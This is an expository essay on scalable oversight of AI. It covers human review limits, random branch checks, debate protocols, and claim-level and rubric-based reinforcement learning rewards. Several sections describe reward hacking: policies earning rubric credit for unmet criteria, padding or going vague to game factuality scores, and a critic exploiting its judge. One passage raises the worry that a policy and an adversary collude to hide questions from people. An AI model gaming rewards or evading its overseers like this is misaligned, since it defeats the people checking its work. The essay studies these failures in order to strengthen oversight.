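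### The limits of human attention

People can't make up for these weaknesses by reading more. If reading a trajectory takes a tenth as long as doing the task by hand, a 27-hour task takes almost three hours to review. Reviewing 400 such tasks, as many as the transcripts Claude models read in full for the system card, would take one person more than half a working year. After another tenfold increase in task length, it would take more than five working years.

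In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how human review changed at a software company that had set out to double its developers' output with AI. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
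| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two thirds, but the company also had 50% more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests also grew, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61. Most of the extra work was approved with a click or went to an AI reviewer, and people didn't find more time for careful review.

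The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that the AI reviewers did an acceptable job. But He and colleagues caution that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that reversals are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. The company had defined success as the number of merged pull requests, which couldn't show that people were reading less of the code. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review depth as well as output, decide in advance which changes can be merged without a human reviewer, and track which code people no longer read.

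## Checking one randomly chosen branch

An overseer that can't read everything could evaluate a sample instead. In the simplest version, it starts with "Is this a good report?", picks one of the subquestions at random, then one of the questions below that, and continues until it reaches a question small enough to answer directly. The verdict on this path becomes the reward for the whole report. The next report gets a new random path.

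Checking one branch takes far less work than evaluating the whole tree. If every question splits into four and the splitting goes six levels deep, the tree has 4⁶ = 4,096 questions at the bottom, called leaves, and 5,461 questions in total. A full evaluation answers all of them, while following a single path takes six steps.

### A single false leaf

Now suppose one leaf is false. The report misquotes a cost estimate by a factor of ten, and its ranking of climate interventions depends on that estimate. Under Ought's rule that every step must pass, the whole report should fail. But a random path reaches this leaf with probability

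(1/4)⁶ = 1/4,096.

If a path doesn't lead to the error, the judge will probably see nothing wrong, because each conclusion follows from the subanswers stated in the report. Someone who knows where the error is can find it every time by pointing, at each level, to the subquestion that contains it.

Checking a random path is more likely to find an error near the top of the tree than one near the bottom. Every path includes the final step from the four main findings to the conclusion, and one path in four includes any given step on the next level. Sampling paths therefore checks an argument's outline fairly well but its details very poorly. Checking more leaves improves the odds slowly, and a 95% chance of finding the false leaf requires 3,892 checks.

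In mathematics, the PCP theorem offers a way around this. Anyone with an efficiently checkable solution can rewrite it so that a reader who looks at only three random bits has a reasonable chance of noticing if it is wrong, because the rewriting in effect spreads a single error across the whole text. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why an overseer can't rely on this method. It needs an exact definition of a correct solution, such as the code of a checking program. Human judgment is a black box, which gives answers without revealing how it reached them, and the theorem is false for computations that consult a black box.

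### When random checks are enough

Random checks work well if errors are common. If a share q of the leaves is false and the overseer checks m leaves at random, it finds at least one false leaf with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

| Share of leaves that are false | 1 check | 10 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 4,096 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.4% |

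The size of the tree doesn't appear in the formula. Random checks will soon catch a policy that invents one citation in ten, whether its report has 40 citations or 40,000.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) turns this into a guarantee for what it calls robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers it relies on, its leaves, change. If a robust report reaches the wrong conclusion, more than a fraction ε of its leaves must be false, so about 1/ε random checks give a good chance of finding a false one. If the report would survive errors in 5% of its leaves, 60 checks give a 95% chance.

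The model must not be able to change its answers after it learns which ones the overseer will check. Otherwise it could answer those few questions correctly and base its conclusion on different answers. Chen and colleagues have the model first send a checksum, a short code computed from all its answers, which helps prevent it from changing them later. When later questions depend on earlier answers, their strongest protocol needs more checks for each additional level of dependence. A version that protects only against models with realistic computing power still needs about 1/ε checks.

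They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind can work for every computation, because some results depend on every answer being right. Chen and colleagues think many tasks can be made robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This is sensible for a question like "Is this study well designed?", although it takes several times the work and does little to correct mistakes that people share. Legal drafting is harder to make robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a news report that a misplaced comma cost the US government $38.4 million.

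### Why large, rare penalties make training noisy

A developer might try to make up for rare detection with a larger penalty, as in the proposal for random audits. Suppose a false leaf raises a report's reward by g. The penalty then has to exceed g divided by the chance of detection, which is 4,096g when one random path is checked. This works on average, but training has to estimate the average from individual reports. At the break-even penalty, a report with the false leaf gains g 4,095 times out of 4,096 and loses 4,095g the other time, so the standard deviation of its reward is about 64g. The policy would have to write about 4,096 such reports before the standard error of the average fell to g, the gain the penalty is meant to cancel.

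Checking one leaf in each of 4,096 reports takes as many leaf checks as evaluating one report completely. When an error occupies a single leaf, random sampling therefore spreads the checks over more reports without reducing the number needed to catch it.

If the algorithm updates the policy after every 1,000 reports, and all of them contain the false leaf, the overseer misses it in 78% of batches. Training on those batches makes the error more common. When the overseer does find it, the penalty pushes the policy away from everything in that report, including the 4,095 true leaves. Training algorithms often limit how much one result can change the policy, which keeps learning stable but weakens the deterrent. If the developer caps the penalty at 100g, the expected penalty is only 2.4% of the gain.

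False alarms add much more noise. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, a sound report also loses 4,096g about 1% of the time. This raises the standard deviation to roughly 410g and the number of reports needed to about 170,000. Rechecking every rejected leaf would remove most of the extra noise, provided the two checks don't make the same mistakes.

Rare detections are still useful when the same error recurs. If a million reports all misquote the same study, checking one random path in each would find the error about 244 times. The developer could then add a check for that study to every evaluation, or use the examples to train a model that recognizes similar mistakes. These remedies don't need an enormous penalty, but they don't help with an error that appears only once.

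### Letting an opponent choose the branch

The overseer could instead follow the branch where an error seems most likely. Christiano has described this as the main advantage of debate over amplification. Amplification may never reach an error deep in the tree during training, but a debater trained to win has an incentive to steer the discussion toward it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares this to watching a game of Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but a beginner who watches one game between strong players gets some evidence about the whole tree. A game of random moves would provide far less evidence, because neither player would exploit the other's mistakes.

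Counting prime numbers illustrates the method. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, one more than the true number. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her claim about the upper half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Checking a random number below one million would almost never have exposed the mistake.

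Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw only six random pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Unlike a debater describing a study, though, the agents could not falsify what they revealed.

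The judge needs to read very little if the opponent chooses well. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge never needs to read more bits than the depth of the computation plus one. The tree with 4,096 leaves is twelve levels deep when written as yes-or-no choices, so twelve bits trace the path and one more gives the answer at the leaf. The judge must read at least twelve bits if the result can depend on any of the leaves. Letting the judge choose some of what it reads at random does not help in the main case they study.

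A real opponent will sometimes choose the wrong branch. If it picks the right one with probability a at each level, it reaches the false leaf with probability a⁶.

| Chance of choosing the right branch at each level | Chance of reaching the false leaf | Average number of reports per detection |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, a random choice | 0.02% | 4,096 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 64 |
| 70% | 12% | 8.5 |
| 90% | 53% | 1.9 |
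| 100% | 100% | 1 |

An opponent that picks the right branch only half the time at each level still finds the error 64 times as often as a random path does. If it picks correctly 90% of the time, a penalty of about twice the gain is enough, and the standard deviation at that penalty is about g, down from 64g. But an opponent that can't locate the error can't reliably choose the branches that lead to it, which is the problem with obfuscated arguments.

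Hubinger has proposed a version of amplification that uses this idea without a full debate. A person splits a question in two, and a separate model, the adversary, predicts which half the policy will answer worse. The procedure then splits only that half further and uses the policy's own answer for the other. Each result also trains the adversary. A perfect adversary would find an error among 4,096 leaves in twelve choices. People could also use the adversary after training to find and inspect the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong.

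One reader suggested flipping a weighted coin for each half to decide whether to examine it, so the procedure could examine both, one or neither. The odds would depend on how likely the adversary rates an error, so even an answer it rates as probably correct could occasionally be checked. Without such checks, no penalty can deter errors in a branch that the adversary never chooses. Hubinger worried that the policy and the adversary might both learn goals of their own and cooperate to keep certain questions away from people. Sending 10% of the paths in random directions would prevent them from hiding a leaf completely, but those paths would reach any particular leaf only about once in 41,000 reports.

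An opponent that looks for the policy's errors may also find errors in the judge. Suppose again that the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves. If the path is random, a sound report loses its reward one time in a hundred. But the tree contains about 41 true leaves that the judge would reject, and a critic rewarded for winning could learn to steer toward one of them every time. Kenton and colleagues' critic found a similar weakness and won almost every debate by writing at length.

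### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives the most precise account of how much work an informed choice of branch can save. They call the protocol doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem would take, and the judge needs far less. In the basic version, debater A writes out every step of its work, debater B points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

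Suppose a procedure that may consult human judgment can settle a yes-or-no question in T steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgments stays fixed no matter how large T is. This holds when people always answer the same question the same way, and they also prove a version for people whose answers vary. The table omits constant factors, and l is the length of a question put to a person.

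| Version | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| B points to a step in A's full record | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| A and B repeatedly halve the computation | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Human answers vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the second row, S is the amount of memory the procedure needs. A states what the memory should contain halfway through, and B chooses which half to dispute, much as in the example about primes. In the third row, K measures sensitivity. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kδ. The protocol saves human judgments only when K is well below the square root of T. A procedure that is sensitive to every step can have a K as large as T, and then the protocol saves none.

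Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Debater A searches for studies, excludes those with clear flaws and analyzes the rest, recording the reason for each decision. For one excluded study, A estimates a 75% chance that a person would see a serious flaw. B disputes this, so the judge puts only that question to a group of human raters. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. An overseer of the climate report could use the same method to examine the 260 studies that the policy read but didn't cite. B would have to find one that was wrongly excluded, and people would judge only that study.

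A constant number of judgments can still be very large. With K = 1, the protocol as published requires about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. Even then, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, and raising that guarantee to 95% takes about 65 repetitions and a majority vote. The theorem establishes how the number of judgments grows, but a practical version of the protocol would need much smaller constants.

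The protocol also depends on demanding assumptions. A must write out its whole argument, which rules out conclusions that the policy can't explain in terms people could check. The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are reliably wrong about some questions. In the caffeine example, A wins by predicting what the raters will say, so if most raters would wrongly dismiss a good study, A's decision to exclude it would count as correct.

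Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which has to be truthful. Irving and colleagues' original debate proposal also depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say is an empirical question in each setting. Random checks of a robust computation avoid these assumptions but can miss a single decisive error.

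After training, Irving and colleagues would let the deployed model answer without a debate, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate protocol without people and trust A's answer only if B raises no objection. The second approach would catch some mistakes left after training, but every query would need a second model and a full record of A's work.

### Sampling the book summaries

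OpenAI's 2021 experiment on summarizing novels is an early practical example of training on parts of a tree. Wu and colleagues began with the opening passages of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added the task of combining the first 10 to 13 into a longer summary. They then sampled from the whole tree by picking a random level and then a random task on that level. With this method, each task near the top is sampled far more often than each task at the bottom, because the top levels have fewer tasks. In the tree with 4,096 leaves, the top question would be checked as often as all the leaves combined.

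Each task was a separate training episode, and the verdict on its summary was the reward for that summary only, not for the whole book. This avoids the rare, enormous penalties of the random-path proposal, but it requires a policy that works through the tree itself, because a policy that writes its report in one go doesn't produce a separate output for each branch that could be rewarded.

Training on the opening part of the tree worked about as well as training on all of it. This is encouraging for sampling, but every task in this tree was a version of summarizing a short text. In an evaluation tree for a climate report, practice at checking quotations may not help a model notice a missing study.

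Training on the whole tree was disappointing, and the last large model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues offered several possible reasons. Summaries near the top depended on flawed summaries below them, and people agreed less about which summary was better when those inputs were incoherent. The sampling may also have been unbalanced, since only about a third of the training tasks came from the bottom level, but this was less likely to be the cause because the last model did worse at every level. They also couldn't rule out a programming error or bad luck.

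The experiment also produced errors that a check of one branch would probably miss. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The model took this as a proposal of marriage, although the rest of the chapter shows it was an invitation to dance. People judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that task, so someone judging this summary could reasonably have approved the mistake.

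### Estimates from partial judgments

Random checks can be more useful for measuring a model's overall accuracy than for rewarding a single answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still able to rule out heart disease.

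In their method, each question has K possible answers, and a different expert is responsible for each one. The researchers pick one expert at random and ask only whether that expert's option is correct. If the expert says no, they record whether the model avoided the option that the expert ruled out. When q̂ is the share of these cases in which it did, they estimate the model's accuracy as

(K − 1)q̂ − (K − 2).

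Suppose there are four options and the model avoids the excluded one 90% of the time. A wrong answer matches the randomly excluded option one time in three, so a model that picks the excluded option 10% of the time is wrong about 30% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

The estimate is unbiased (right on average), but to match the precision of fully labeled questions, the researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many partial judgments, where A is the true accuracy. That is about four times as many in the example, and 71 times as many with K = 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

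Yin and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of difficult exam questions. With 300 full labels, the estimate of a small model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, compared with 8 points for 300 partial judgments. Combining full labels with a larger number of partial ones reduced the standard deviation to 1.8 points. The team also used partial judgments to guide two programs that search for better ways to organize several model calls. The resulting systems beat human-designed workflows on three benchmarks. However, the researchers reported whichever of two scoring methods worked better, and they generated the experts' judgments from known answers. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which a climate report doesn't have.

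For a single answer, the formula gives a score of 1 if the model avoids the excluded option and −(K − 2) if it doesn't. With 16 options the low score is −14, and with 4,096 it would be −4,094. These are the same rare, large penalties that make random paths a noisy source of rewards. The noise is much less of a problem when a developer averages thousands of scores to compare two systems.

A developer could use random leaves in this way to test an opponent that chooses the branches during training. If 3,000 random checks across many reports find no false leaves, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of leaves are false. But if each report's tree has 4,096 leaves, an error rate just below 0.1% would still mean an average of almost 4.1 false leaves per report.

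## Claim-level checks as rewards in reinforcement learning

An answer of a few paragraphs is short enough for an overseer to check every claim. Since 2025, several teams have trained models with rewards that combine separate verdicts on an answer's claims. These experiments come close to the original proposal because the overseer breaks the answer into claims during training, while the policy still writes it in a single pass.

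### From an answer to a reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions at length from memory. Suppose the question is how far reducing food waste would cut emissions. Computing one reward takes four steps:

1. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, lists the factual claims in the answer.
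2. A program searches Google for evidence on each claim.
3. The larger model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. The untrained version of the policy compares the answer with one of its own and picks the better one.

The first three steps follow VeriScore, an existing method for measuring factual accuracy. If the answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is

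F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB,

where B is 1 if the new answer wins the comparison and 0 otherwise. The first term is roughly the answer's precision, the share of its claims that are supported. The second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The developers choose the weights λ and μ.

Here are the rewards for a long answer with some mistakes and a short answer with none, assuming that λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1, and only the long answer wins its comparison.

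| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision term | Detail term | Relevance term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 20 | 14 | 0.667 | 0.027 | 0.1 | 0.794 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.764 |

The short answer scores higher on precision alone, even though the long one contains 11 more correct facts. Adding a claim lowers the expected precision term if the claim's chance of being right is below the current precision. For the long answer, any claim with less than a 67% chance of being right is therefore better left out. The detail term lowers this threshold only to 66% with λ = 0.01 and to 58% with λ = 0.1.

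Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried several combinations of the three terms. They used a separate model, GPT-4o, to judge how often each trained model's answers were better than the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
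| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The researchers had found that rewarding factual accuracy alone could make answers much shorter. In this comparison, the model instead added true statements that had little to do with the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The second trained model in the table has the best precision but the lowest preference rate of the five, so a developer who looked only at the claim checks would have picked it. For their main model, the researchers set the detail weight to zero and kept precision and relevance.

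Checking also had to become much faster, because the original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and model calls in parallel, but checking still used 32 high-end processors, as many as they used to update the policy.

### Checking the whole answer at once

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) checks each answer as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. Its verifier, a model with 32 billion parameters, compares the answer with eight passages from web pages saved in advance. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. This check processes answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

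They compared the two rewards on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with VeriScore. The rewards differed more in their effect on general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges answers to everyday requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. The researchers read the answers and found that the VeriScore model had become vague, tending to make broad statements that are hard to get wrong rather than specific ones that a reader could use. However, their VeriScore reward apparently had no relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had also found that answers got worse without one.

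The binary reward doesn't reward padding, because an extra true claim can't raise a score of 1. On biographies, training reduced the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims.

But a useful answer earns no more reward than an empty one, since "I don't know" also scores 1. A separate penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the answers informative. When the researchers made that penalty too weak, the policy learned to write very short answers. Tripling it solved the problem.

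An all-or-nothing reward for long work has the same problem as Ought's rule that every step must pass. If the climate report made 400 claims and each had a 99% chance of being right, the report would be free of errors less than 2% of the time.

### A checklist and a small verifier

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed both omission and cost. Before training, the Baidu researchers had the model answer each question eight times, split the answers into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They turned the important true claims into a checklist, which was about 11 facts long for their 14-billion-parameter model. They used both the true and the false claims to train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

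During training, the policy's answer earns three scores: the share of the checklist it covers correctly, its accuracy on the checklist facts it mentions, and the small model's average rating of all its claims. The best weights were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Suppose an answer gets 6 of 10 checklist facts right, contradicts 1 and omits 3, and its claims have an average rating of 0.8. It scores

0.6/4 + 0.857/4 + 0.8/2 = 0.764.

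A terse answer that mentions only 2 of the facts, both correctly, and has an average rating of 0.95 scores 0.775. The terse answer still wins, but by 0.011, whereas it would have won by 0.15 on the rating alone. (The full reward also includes terms for general quality, format and length.)

A policy trained on the rating alone may omit a lot. On one set of questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but a score for the number of supported facts fell from 0.66 to 0.37. On a harder set, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 15.3% of the time. Training on all three scores instead raised precision on the Wikipedia questions to 55.2% and the score for supported facts slightly, to 0.68. On the harder set, the judge preferred this model's answers to the untrained model's 65.5% of the time.

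Because the searching happens in advance, the Baidu reward took 2.0 seconds per answer when run in parallel, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore, and used less than 1% as many input tokens. The preparation took 20 hours, but the checklists and the small model can serve several training runs.

| Reward | Policy | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore with relevance | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 45.0% to 68.1% | 23.5 to 29.0 | Preferred 54.4% of the time |
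| Binary | Qwen3, 8 billion | 38.1% to 62.5% | 8.8 to 8.6, on biographies | AlpacaEval 54.7 to 53.9 |
| Checklist and small verifier | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 46.8% to 61.2%, on biographies | About 39 to 50, on general questions | Preferred 94.6% of the time, on general questions |

The rows are based on different questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last preference rate also makes its method look better than it is, because the comparison model had never been trained to answer questions.

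A later test makes the gains look less dependable. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained several models with the VeriScore and binary rewards, then scored them on a combined measure of precision and the number of supported claims. Llama 3.1 8B improved by more than six points with either reward. Qwen3 8B, on which the binary reward had looked so good, went from 65.6 to 65.8 with that reward and to 65.2 with VeriScore. The larger Qwen3 14B gained one or two points.

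Luo and colleagues got better results from the same claim checks by using them to write training examples. They scored each step of a model's reasoning with VeriScore and labeled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then revised the answer to remove or soften whatever depended on unreliable steps, without adding anything new. The model learned to write the labels as it reasoned, and then the revised answer. This raised Qwen3 8B to 69.1 and Llama 3.1 8B to 71.8. Developers would therefore do well to try using claim checks to improve training examples before building a reward from them.

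A climate report that cites only favorable studies could still have 100% precision, and these teams didn't measure how often training leads to such one-sided answers. With a checklist of five findings from each side, such a report could earn at most half the credit for coverage. But the Baidu checklists contain only facts that the untrained model produced in one of its eight attempts, so they leave out any study the model never mentioned.

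### How finely to split

The score also depends on what counts as one claim. For example, suppose the sentence "A 2019 study by researchers in Leeds, published in a British journal, found that halving food waste would cut emissions by 30%" is correct except for the 30%. It scores 0% if checked as a single claim but 75% if split into four, because the date, the city and the journal are correct. A model trained on scores from the finer split could learn to surround doubtful figures with details that are easy to get right.

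Very fine splitting also makes verification less accurate. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of splitting text before a small verifier checks the pieces. A sentence or short passage counted as supported only if every piece passed. The accuracy score in the table balances performance on supported and unsupported text.

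| Method of splitting | Average number of pieces | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp, which learns when to split | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 65.5 |

About eight pieces worked best. With fewer, the verifier has to judge several facts at once. With more, pieces lose the context they need to make sense, and each extra piece is another chance for a false alarm. These methods also differ in more than the number of pieces, since DyDecomp used other models, and the trained splitter did better than VeriScore's instructions with almost the same number. The splitter was trained with a reward for leading the verifier to the right verdict, plus a checklist for properties such as keeping necessary qualifiers.

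How the overseer combines the verdicts also matters. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, trained a model to check a claim by asking and answering questions. They scored each question on whether the evidence could answer it, whether it addressed one point, and whether the model's answer was correct. They multiplied these scores because adding them would have let the model offset a failure on one with better scores on the others. If a question passes the first two tests and fails the third, the average is 0.67 but the product is 0.

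They also needed to know whether each question was useful. A judge model that rated relevance directly gave about 0.9 to almost every question, including ones that led to the wrong verdict. So they removed each question in turn and checked whether the verdict changed. They used the lowest question score as the score for the whole set, so that several good questions couldn't offset a harmful one.

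### Criteria instead of facts

A search can't confirm many of the qualities of a good answer, but a rubric can list them as criteria for a particular question, such as "explains which stages of food production the estimate includes." In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for medical and scientific questions, usually from a reference answer. A judge model then used the rubric to score the policy's answers.

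In one version, the judge marks each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share that pass. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and warnings about common mistakes 0.9. If there are two essential criteria and one of each other kind, an answer that fails only one essential criterion scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74.

In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall, which is some evidence against the view that an overseer should judge each part separately. Much of the benefit may come from deciding in advance what to look for. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, policies trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than policies trained on a plain rating of the whole answer. On a multiple-choice science test, the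 gain was up to 7%.

A further experiment on HealthBench helps to separate the causes.

| What the judge used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, and turning it into criteria adds another four points. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise," worked less well than a rubric for each question, because it missed what each question required. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes experiments in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with definite answers worked better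 than using either alone.

### Learning to satisfy the rubric

HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so a policy might score well on it by learning what graders accept. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they identified the criteria that the verifier had just started marking as met and used three leading models to check whether the answers really met them. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

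| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak verifier seemed usable at the start of training, when it was right on 83% of criteria, but by the end, most of what the policy was learning was how to get credit for criteria it hadn't met. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the stronger verifier kept improving.

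The researchers sorted about 53,000 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, a criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted an answer that covered only some. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. Splitting the criteria further could help with the first group but would do little for the other two.

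Even the stronger verifier couldn't compensate for gaps in the rubric. Leading models preferred the trained policy's answers when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers when they judged without it. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded an answer for including particular things, and few criteria penalized it for what else it contained, so a longer answer had more chances to earn credit.

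One remedy is to stop training at the right time. If the policy has learned to meet a rubric, adding the rubric to its instructions should change its answers very little. Mahmoud and colleagues generated answers with the rubric in the instructions, then calculated how much less probable the same answers were without it. This gap closely tracked the score from the three leading models, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was smallest within 100 training steps of their highest score. The weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end, so a developer couldn't have used it to decide when to stop. But the gap only measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't be used to detect problems the rubric doesn't cover.

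Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at every training step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. This should make it harder to tailor answers to one list, though a verifier that accepts vague wording may do so under any criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives separate credit for covering a point and for supporting it. It also revises the criteria in response to the policy's mistakes, while keeping what the original rubric was meant to require.

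### Grading subtasks

An agent that searches, reads and writes also has subtasks that an overseer can grade. Using the policy itself as the grader takes the fewest resources, but a policy that trains on its own grades can raise them without doing better work. Three designs from 2026 limit this problem in different ways.

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, let the policy divide a reward but not increase it. An outside check first gives the whole attempt a reward R. The policy then grades each subtask g from 1 to 5, and the subtask's share is

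R(g − 1) / (sum of g − 1 over all subtasks).

If R is 0.4 and the grades for searching, reading and writing are 5, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.27, 0.13 and 0. If the policy gave itself 5 for everything, the shares would be equal but still add up to 0.4. The training algorithm compares each share with those of other attempts, so a good search can earn credit even when the write-up fails. The fixed total gives weaker protection when subtasks have different weights, because moving credit to the heaviest subtask can increase the attempt's weighted score even though the total stays at 0.4.

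Success rose by 11.5 points in a simulated science laboratory and by 9.8 in a navigation game. On two research tasks, including one in which the agent wrote long reports from sources, any gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers' diagnostics had suggested this, because performance on the subtasks varied little between attempts. Of the four tasks, the long-report task is the most like the climate report, so the method may not help with the latter.

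*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a policy that delegates subtasks to copies of itself. The parent writes a rubric before the copy starts work and can't change it afterwards, because a rubric written later could be fitted to whatever the copy had done. Another copy then scores the finished work against the rubric.

Freezing isn't enough, because the policy could still learn to write easy rubrics. Rewarding rubrics for success on the main task wouldn't prevent this, because the same network writes the rubrics and does the work, and both could change in ways that raise scores without any improvement. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran the same subtask several times, used an outside judge to find which attempts had succeeded, and trained the policy to write rubrics that rank successes above failures. A rubric that passes every attempt then earns little. The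 full method beat earlier ones by an average of 5.4 points on one set of text-based tasks and 13.1 on another. Training on these rubric scores also worked better than training on the judge's verdicts directly, while rubrics from a policy that hadn't been trained to write them helped little.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) computes rewards without a judge. One model explores a simulated environment, completes a task it invented and saves the environment's state after each subtask. A second model then attempts the same task. It receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds, and otherwise a reward equal to the share of saved states it reached. Without this partial credit, a group of attempts that all failed would receive the same reward, and comparing them would provide no training signal.

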